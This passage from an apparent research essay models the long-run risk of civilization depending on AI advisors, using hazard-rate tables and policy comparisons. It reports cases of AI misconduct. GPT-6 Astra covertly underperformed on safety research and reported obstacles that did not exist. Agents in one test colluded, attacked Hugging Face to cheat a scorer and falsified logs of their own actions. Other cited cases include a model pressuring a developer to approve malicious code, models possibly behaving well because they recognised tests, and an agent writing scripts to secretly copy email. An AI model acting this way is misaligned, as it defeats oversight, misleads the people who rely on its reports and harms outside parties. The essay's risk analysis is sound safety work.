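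Results from the newer release are less clear. Only five of its ten most capable models had enough runs from separate batches, and three of those five had intervals below 1. When Zhao used only tasks whose length was measured by timing people rather than estimated, none of the ten models had an interval below 1.

These results depend on assumptions that, as Zhao says, the data cannot verify:

- Runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If something such as shared infrastructure makes them succeed or fail together, the hazard can falsely appear to rise. This is why Zhao prefers pairs of runs from different batches.
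- The spread of difficulty is the same for short tasks as for long ones.
- The success rate of single runs follows the log-logistic curve.
- A long task behaves like a short one that has gone on for longer. METR's data never include the same task at several lengths, so a rising hazard might mean only that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs.

Zhao also relies on a particular choice of tasks, and tested many models without correcting for the number of tests. It seems best to treat it as unknown whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. A much better test would give agents shorter and longer versions of the same tasks, several times each.

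### From failed tasks to catastrophic advice

Even a perfect answer to that question would not give the advice hazard. When an agent fails one of METR's tasks, an automatic scorer records the failure and nobody acts on the result. Failure rates on tasks therefore bear mainly on the chance that advice is wrong, which is only the first step toward catastrophe. They may not measure even that chance well, because advice on a grave decision rarely has a correct answer that a program can check.

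Ord's hazard also runs on a different timescale, covering the minutes of one task and restarting with the next, so a fall in the hazard during a task is no evidence about whether advisors will be safer in a thousand years. The constant-rate model, taken literally, also gives odd results at the reliability that civilization needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 99.999% reliability only on tasks that take a human about half a second.

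The lessons that carry over are mainly warnings about method. A falling failure rate in a varied collection of decisions may only reflect differences between the decisions. Curves that agree where failures are common can differ greatly where failures are rare. Repeated runs separate these effects better than a more elaborate curve does, so people who test advisors should ask each question many times and publish the results for each one.

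Some evidence from 2026 is closer to bad advice. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of its model's work on safety research. Staff noticed that the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. The model met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the original sessions, OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

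OpenAI has no evidence that the model did this strategically. One of its researchers suggests that the model treats the tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. Someone who saw only one piece of its work would probably have taken it for the model's best effort. The model met about three-eighths fewer criteria in the comparison, which covered only coding tasks and one model. Nobody knows how often an equivalent loss of quality would lead to a disaster.

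### Evidence of betrayal

The best-documented case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, on a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

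The AI systems also learned to falsify records of their own actions, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This matters for an AI advisor because people would use such records to catch its errors.

The conditions were unusual because the agents had been assigned to break into software, and many of them had received tasks that were impossible by accident. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and lacked a complete record of the messages.

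The rate we get from the incident depends on the denominator we choose. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but only a few percent of all the agents in the test did. We could also count the incident as one attack in one test, or one attack in a year. The 700 agents persuaded and organised one another, so their actions do not count as 700 independent betrayals.

A very large denominator can mislead, as Anthropic's search for incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems shows. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four such cases, all in tests from the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts,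 missed one of the four. A second search, of about 481 million, found nothing else as serious.

If each of those 481 million transcripts had been an independent opportunity for a worse betrayal, the 3/n rule would limit its chance to about 6 in a billion per transcript. A civilization that consulted its advisors a billion times a year could still face about six such betrayals annually. The actual limit is weaker, because the transcripts are not independent and most of them gave the model no chance to do anything terrible. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had picked out, and it may have missed some cases because of a failing it shares with the models under review.

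A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes another incident, in which a model pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested.

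That disagreement greatly affects how much a clean test should reduce suspicion of an advisor. Suppose someone has 10% credence that an advisor is treacherous. If a treacherous advisor would misbehave in 1% of tests, independently, then 300 clean tests reduce the credence to about 0.5%. If it would recognise every test and behave well in it, the credence stays at 10% however many tests are run.

OpenAI disclosed a further case on 18 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but says it is uncertain. The case is further evidence that agents sometimes act against their users' interests outside hacking tests, but estimating how often would require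 the number of comparable sessions.

### Why a rating of "low" is not a rate

AI developers also publish overall judgements of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that a model misuses its position inside an important organisation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, explains how Anthropic reaches its rating and lists eight ways the harm could come about, including one in which a model undermines decisions in a major government. The commentary treats harm by other routes, and harm from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered, as separate terms. It then breaks the remaining risk into probabilities that should be multiplied, but describes them in words such as "low" and "somewhat low" instead of numbers.

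The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If they are good at it, the absence of observed scheming is only weak evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic lists this dependence among the report's limitations, along with the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that their behaviour changes suddenly as they grow.

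Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low". According to a news item on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious word because of uncertainty after the recent incidents, so the change does not reflect a higher measured rate. An earlier Anthropic report, which rated the risk "very low but not negligible", covered innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as well as dangerous goals, so a single rating of this kind does not separate misadvice from betrayal.

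Outside reviewers have partly checked these judgements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes their review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. METR had much more access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that catastrophic risks from automated AI research were low for the models of 15 July but adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic again rated misalignment risk "low" for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed.

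Risk ratings such as "low" are useful for deciding whether to deploy a particular model now. Converting them into a hazard per century requires knowing what probability "low" stands for, how long it applies and whether it would hold for later models. If "low" means a 0.01% chance of catastrophe every six months, the risk over a century is about 2%, but if it means 1%, the risk is about 87%. The ratings also assume that people are still monitoring the models and could withdraw them, which would no longer be true under permanent dependence.

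### Recording an estimate

No source gives a value for a, so modellers can only build one from parts and show where each part came from. The table does this for the running example of 40 grave decisions per century. Its numbers are invented, and only the layout is a recommendation.

| Entry | Range | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a grave decision is wrong | 0.5% to 5% | Error rates on less serious questions with known answers |
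| People follow the wrong advice | 50% to 100% | Records of how people use their advisors |
| Nobody catches the error in time | 10% to 50% | Audits with deliberately planted errors |
| Civilization cannot recover | 0.1% to 5% | Judgement |
| Extra hazard from failures no test has covered | 20% credence in 1% per century | Judgement |

Multiplying the low ends of the first four ranges gives a hazard of 0.001% per century, and multiplying the high ends gives about 4.9%. With b at 0.01%, the 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 145v in the first case and 0.3v in the second. The four values are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their ranges, though growing trust could raise several of them together. The middle values used earlier (2%, 50%, 10% and 1%) give a hazard of 0.04% and a value of 32v. Reporting only 32v would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

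The last row needs its own entry because better data on the other rows cannot reduce it. It covers, for example, an advisor that recognises every test, or one that turns treacherous only when it has an opportunity that no tester can safely create. Omitting the row is the same as entering zero. With the middle values for everything else, a 20% credence in an extra 1% per century lowers the value of the cut from 32v to about 26v, and an 80% credence lowers it to about 8v. A separate entry lets readers who disagree with the credence replace it without redoing the rest.

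Each entry should also give a date and name the systems it describes. Tests of the next model may narrow the range in the first row within months, but the chance of recovery has the widest range of the four and depends much more on people than on the model. Exercises where institutions work without their AI advisors for a time would give some evidence about the chance of recovery, at least while some people still remember how to work that way.

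## Comparing permanent dependence with temporary reliance and with none

Whether an advice hazard of 0.1% per century is acceptable or reckless depends on the risk civilization would face without the advice. The example in this section, which is also illustrative, keeps the advice hazard a at 0.1% per century and the background risk b at 0.01% while civilization relies on AI, and assumes a total risk of 1% per century without AI advice. It measures value in centuries, all worth the same, starting from the end of the perilous period.

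### Three policies

With *no reliance*, civilization faces a 1% risk in every century, so its future is worth 0.99/0.01 = 99 centuries. With *permanent dependence*, the risk is 0.11% per century, including the standing hazard from the advice, so the future is worth about 908 centuries, or about nine times as much.

*Temporary reliance* means using AI advice for ten centuries to build safeguards that work without it, such as defences against pandemics and institutions with their own trained experts. Civilization has a 98.9% chance of surviving those ten centuries, which contribute about 9.9 centuries of expected value. The rest depends on the safeguards:

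- If they hold the total risk at 0.05% afterwards, the later future is worth 1,999 centuries and the policy is worth 9.9 + 0.989 × 1,999, or about 1,990.
- If they fade and the risk returns to 1%, the policy is worth 9.9 + 0.989 × 99, or about 108.

Temporary reliance can therefore be more than twice as good as permanent dependence, or barely better than never using the advice.

### Break-even points

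Permanent dependence is better than no reliance if its combined risk is below the 1% per century that civilization would face without the advice. This requires (1−b)(1−a) to be above 0.99. With b at 0.01%, a must be below 1 − 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.99% per century. If the risk without the advice were only 0.1%, a would have to be below about 0.09%, so the example's value of 0.1% for a would be too high.

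Similarly, stopping is better than continuing if the risk after stopping is below about 0.11%. Only the later risk matters because both policies are identical until the tenth century. The length of the reliance does not affect this threshold. Growth in the value of later centuries does not affect it either, provided the growth is the same under both policies, because a lower constant risk gives a better chance of reaching every later century.

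Growth does matter when people are unsure whether the safeguards will last. Let p be the chance that they hold the risk at 0.05%, with the risk otherwise returning to 1% for good. Stopping is then better than continuing if

1,999p + 99(1 − p) > 908

which requires p to be above about 43%. If the value of a century grows linearly from the end of the perils, p has to be above only about 21%, because growth adds most to the longest futures.

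Spending longer on the safeguards reduces the policy's value only slightly. If civilization relies on the advice for 100 centuries instead of ten, and the safeguards then work, the policy is worth about 1,890 centuries instead of 1,990. Making the safeguards one percentage point more likely to last adds about 19 centuries. But a long delay could make dependence permanent by accident. If each century of reliance carries a 1% chance that people lose the ability to stop, a plan to stop after 100 centuries is worth about 1,270 centuries, compared with 1,880 for a plan to stop after ten.

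Centuries with AI advice might be richer and more comfortable. A civilization with working safeguards would still do better to stop taking advice unless a century without it were worth less than about 45% of a century with it. The case for stopping is stronger if people who make their own decisions have better lives.

### Whether people could stop

The example assumes that people who decide to stop will succeed, but competition or hostile AIs could prevent them. Starting with less capable AIs would make recovery from a bad choice somewhat more likely, though Redwood Research doesn't consider this promising.

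Redwood Research mentions a long pause for alignment research and, as an end state that people might accept, a handover to emulated human minds (computer copies of human brains). It thinks both would probably be harder to reach than successful deference. A planner who assumes temporary reliance therefore has to say what will replace the advisors as well as when they will go.

Withdrawal could itself cause a catastrophe, for example if hospitals and power grids could not run without the advisors. In the example, if the safeguards are certain to work afterwards, withdrawal is better than permanent dependence as long as this one-off risk is below about 55%. The threshold is so high because the example assumes that the safeguards halve the later risk forever. People alive at the time might reasonably refuse to risk their lives for that benefit.

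A ten-century plan also depends on the cooperation of people who had no part in making it. Thorstad points out that each generation suffers only a tiny part of the harm from an existential catastrophe and can do little to monitor or punish later generations. He also asks whether it is ethical to bind people who had no say in the agreement. The last generation to rely on the advice would have to accept the disruption of stopping, mostly to benefit people in distant centuries. It could easily leave the job to the next generation, which would have the same reason to wait.

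The safeguards may also share the advisors' faults, since the advisors would help build them. A treacherous advisor could leave a weakness to exploit later, and an honest one could overlook the same danger in both its advice and the safeguards. A modeller who estimates p separately from a will miss this connection.

Economists have studied an easier version of the problem, in which society adopts a risky technology gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models adoption across many sectors while society learns about the risk of misuse. It finds that the best path is gradual and usually speeds up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth calls for slower adoption.

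Gans (2024) also studies how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, and describes their result as a precautionary motive for delay. He notes that caution has drawbacks too, citing a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it appeared that legal liability might be extended. A standing threat to withdraw AI advisors might similarly discourage work on improving them.

Gradual adoption suits AI advice because people could compare the sectors that use it with those that don't, and the sectors without it would keep their own skills. People would learn less about existential catastrophe this way than about ordinary accidents, since nobody could learn from the catastrophe itself. But gradual adoption might keep civilization from becoming dependent before it had learned anything.

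### The option to stop when warnings are unreliable

The ability to stop is most valuable if people can also go back to the advice. Suppose civilization gives up the advice for a one-century trial and returns to it if the safeguards don't work. A failed trial loses about eight centuries of expected value, because civilization faces a 1% hazard rate for that century. A successful trial gains about 1,090 centuries. The trial is worth making if the safeguards have at least a 0.7% chance of working, compared with the 43% needed for an irreversible choice.

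This assumes that people can tell whether the trial worked. They would learn almost nothing from surviving the century, since they would have a 99% chance of surviving even if the safeguards had failed. They would need other evidence, such as the results of exercises or of smaller disasters that tested the safeguards. If getting that evidence took ten centuries, the trial would be worthwhile only with a chance of success above about 7%.

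People might instead keep taking the advice and stop only if something seems wrong. Suppose the advisor has a 10% chance of being bad, with an advice hazard of 5% per century instead of 0.1%. Depending on it forever is worth about 908 centuries if it is sound and 19 if it is bad, or 819 on average. A perfect warning at the start would let people abandon a bad advisor and face the 1% risk instead, raising the average to 827. The option to stop adds only eight centuries because the fallback is so poor.

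False alarms can easily make the option worse than useless. Abandoning a sound advisor for good loses 809 centuries, so even if the warning catches every bad advisor, acting on it does harm on average when more than about 1.1% of sound advisors set it off. Better safeguards help a great deal:

| Risk after stopping | Value of a perfect warning | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate | The same if the warning misses half of bad advisors |
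|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 centuries | 1.1% | 0.55% |
| 0.2% | 48 centuries | 13% | 6.5% |

A recurring risk of false alarms is worse. If a sound advisor has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm in each century, and people respond by permanently returning to the 1% risk, the future is worth about 523 centuries instead of 908. If people could instead suspend the advice for a century, learn whether the alarm was false and then resume, a false alarm would reduce the future's value by eight centuries instead of 809.

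The main problem with betrayal is missed warnings, since a treacherous advisor may behave well in every test. Redwood Research adds that some forms of misalignment might appear only at large scale or after long periods of work. Developers might also deploy an AI they knew was scheming, so even an accurate warning might not lead anyone to stop.

If the warning catches only one bad advisor in ten, the option in the example is worth less than one century, even without false alarms. An advantage of temporary reliance is that stopping on a fixed date doesn't depend on a warning. However, a treacherous advisor that knew the date would have a reason to act before it.

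### What dependence does to priorities

People today can try to reduce the risk of the perilous period or make the later advice safer. The values here again count from today. With two perilous centuries and a 20% risk in each, humanity has a 64% chance of reaching the period of reliance. Under permanent dependence, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 14.6v.

Now suppose that an action cuts the advice hazard by 10% in every century of reliance, from 0.1% to 0.09%. Thorstad derives a formula for a lasting cut in one risk among several, which he uses for biological risk. With the advice hazard in its place, the expected future grows by

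fa / (h(h − fa))

centuries, where f is the fraction of the advice hazard that the action removes and h is the combined risk before the cut. With f = 10%, that is 0.01% divided by the product of 0.11% and 0.10%, or about 91 centuries. Multiplying by the 64% chance of reaching them gives about 58v, which is four times the value of cutting this century's risk.

The lasting cut is more valuable as long as a is more than about a third of b. Its advantage also depends on the danger of the present period. If the risk in each perilous century were 50%, the two actions would be worth about the same, because humanity would be less likely to reach the period in which it would benefit from safer advice. These comparisons leave out cost. In the example, the lasting cut would be the worse investment if it cost more than four times as much as the other action.

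Permanence accounts for nearly all of the 58v. If the advice hazard returns to 0.1% after some time, the cut is worth much less:

| How long the cut lasts | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.06v |
| 10 centuries | 0.6v |
| 100 centuries | 5.5v |
| 1,000 centuries | 37v |
| Forever | 58v |

It has to last about 290 centuries, or 29,000 years, to match a 10% cut in this century's risk.

Thorstad doubts that anything people do now could last so long. He accepts that new international institutions might reduce risk for several centuries, but asks whether they or their successors would still exist millions of years from now. He also shows that, in the Simple Model, eliminating all risk for the next N centuries adds only N centuries' worth of value. The same holds after the perils, so eliminating all risk for the first ten centuries of reliance would be worth 6.4v today, less than half the value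 of a 10% cut in this century's risk.

Muñoz Morán gives two reasons to doubt claims that an effect will last a long time. Political or technological change may undo the effect, as when a new government repeals a law restricting computing power for AI. Someone else might also have done the same thing later, in which case acting first only brings the improvement forward. If later engineers would have found the same way to make advice safer after ten centuries of reliance, finding it now is worth 0.6v rather than 58v.

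In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad also calculates what a cut of f in *every* century would be worth:

f/(1 − f) × v/r

This formula gives Thorstad's result that a permanent 10% cut is worth only 0.56v when the risk is 20% per century. Because this value is inversely proportional to the risk, the same cut is worth about 101v at a later risk of 0.11%, or 65v after allowing for the chance of surviving the perils. The advice hazard alone accounts for 58v of that 65v. Thorstad's low figure therefore doesn't apply to a much safer period, though his doubt about whether effects last still applies.

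Permanent dependence might be a rare case in which people today could affect risk in distant centuries. If civilization locks in an advisor's goals or the procedure for correcting it, a choice made at the start could last as long as the dependence. Any mistakes in that choice would also persist, and the choice would lose its effect if each new advisor replaced the old design.

The choice of policy changes these priorities. If civilization will rely on advice for only ten centuries and the safeguards will then work, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 32v, while cutting the advice hazard by 10% is worth 1.3v. If people are unsure about the safeguards, making them one percentage point more likely to last is worth about 12v. Someone who expects temporary reliance should therefore spend more on the safeguards than on small improvements to the advice, unless improving the advice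 is far cheaper.

### Checking the model

The simplest check is to change one input at a time and see whether the ranking of the policies changes. Unless a row gives a different value, this table assumes that temporary reliance lasts ten centuries and leaves a total risk of 0.05%. The values are in centuries, counted from the end of the perils.

| Change to the example | No reliance | Permanent dependence | Temporary reliance |
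|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 908 | 1,990 |
| Advice hazard is 0.01% | 99 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Advice hazard is 1% | 99 | 98 | 1,820 |
| Advice hazard halves every 100 centuries | 99 | 8,670 | 1,990 |
| Risk without advice is 0.1% | 999 | 908 | 1,990 |
| Safeguards fade and the risk returns to 1% | 99 | 908 | 108 |
| Background risk with advice is 0.001% | 99 | 989 | 1,990 |
| Value grows linearly | 9,900 | 826,000 | 3.97 million |

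The ranking depends on how large the advice hazard is and how it changes over time, on the risk without advice, and on whether the safeguards last. In the example, lowering the background risk during reliance hardly matters, because a is ten times as large as that risk. Linear growth makes every value larger and widens the gaps, but doesn't change the ranking. The length and danger of the perilous period don't change it either, because they reduce the chance of reaching each of the three futures by the same proportion.

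Even a small credence that later risk will be very low can change the ranking. Bentham's Bulldog uses such a credence to defend the value of reducing existential risk, but it also affects the choice between policies. If the safeguards had a 1% chance of lowering the total risk to one in a million per century, that would add about 9,900 centuries to expected survival under temporary reliance. Permanent dependence would gain as much from a 1% chance that the sum of a and b was that low. The comparison would then depend mostly on which policy was more likely to achieve near-perfect safety, and very little on the figures in the table.

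Some mistakes reverse a result without making it look implausible:

| Mistake | What the modeller concludes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the background risk at 0.01% after civilization gives up the advice | No reliance is worth 9,999 centuries, so it is better than dependence | No reliance is worth 99 |
| Entering an advice hazard of 0.1% per century as 0.1% per year | Dependence is worth about 9.5 centuries, so it is worse than no reliance | Dependence is worth 908 |
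| Comparing only the first century's hazards when a halves every 100 centuries | Stopping is better, because 0.05% is below 0.11% | Dependence is worth 8,670 and stopping 1,990 |
| Averaging a 90% credence in a = 1% and a 10% credence in one in a million | Dependence is worth 109 centuries, so it is worse than an alternative with a 0.2% risk, worth 499 | Dependence is worth about 1,080 |
| Treating a ten-century cut in the advice hazard as permanent | The cut is worth 58v, four times as much as cutting this century's risk | The cut is worth 0.6v |

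The first mistake is especially easy to make because a modeller who removes a from the formula may forget that the advice was also keeping b low. Writing down a separate pair of hazards for each policy, along with the period and the unit of time, prevents this mistake and also reveals errors in the units. Calculating the whole survival curve under each hypothesis, instead of comparing single hazards, reveals the remaining mistakes.
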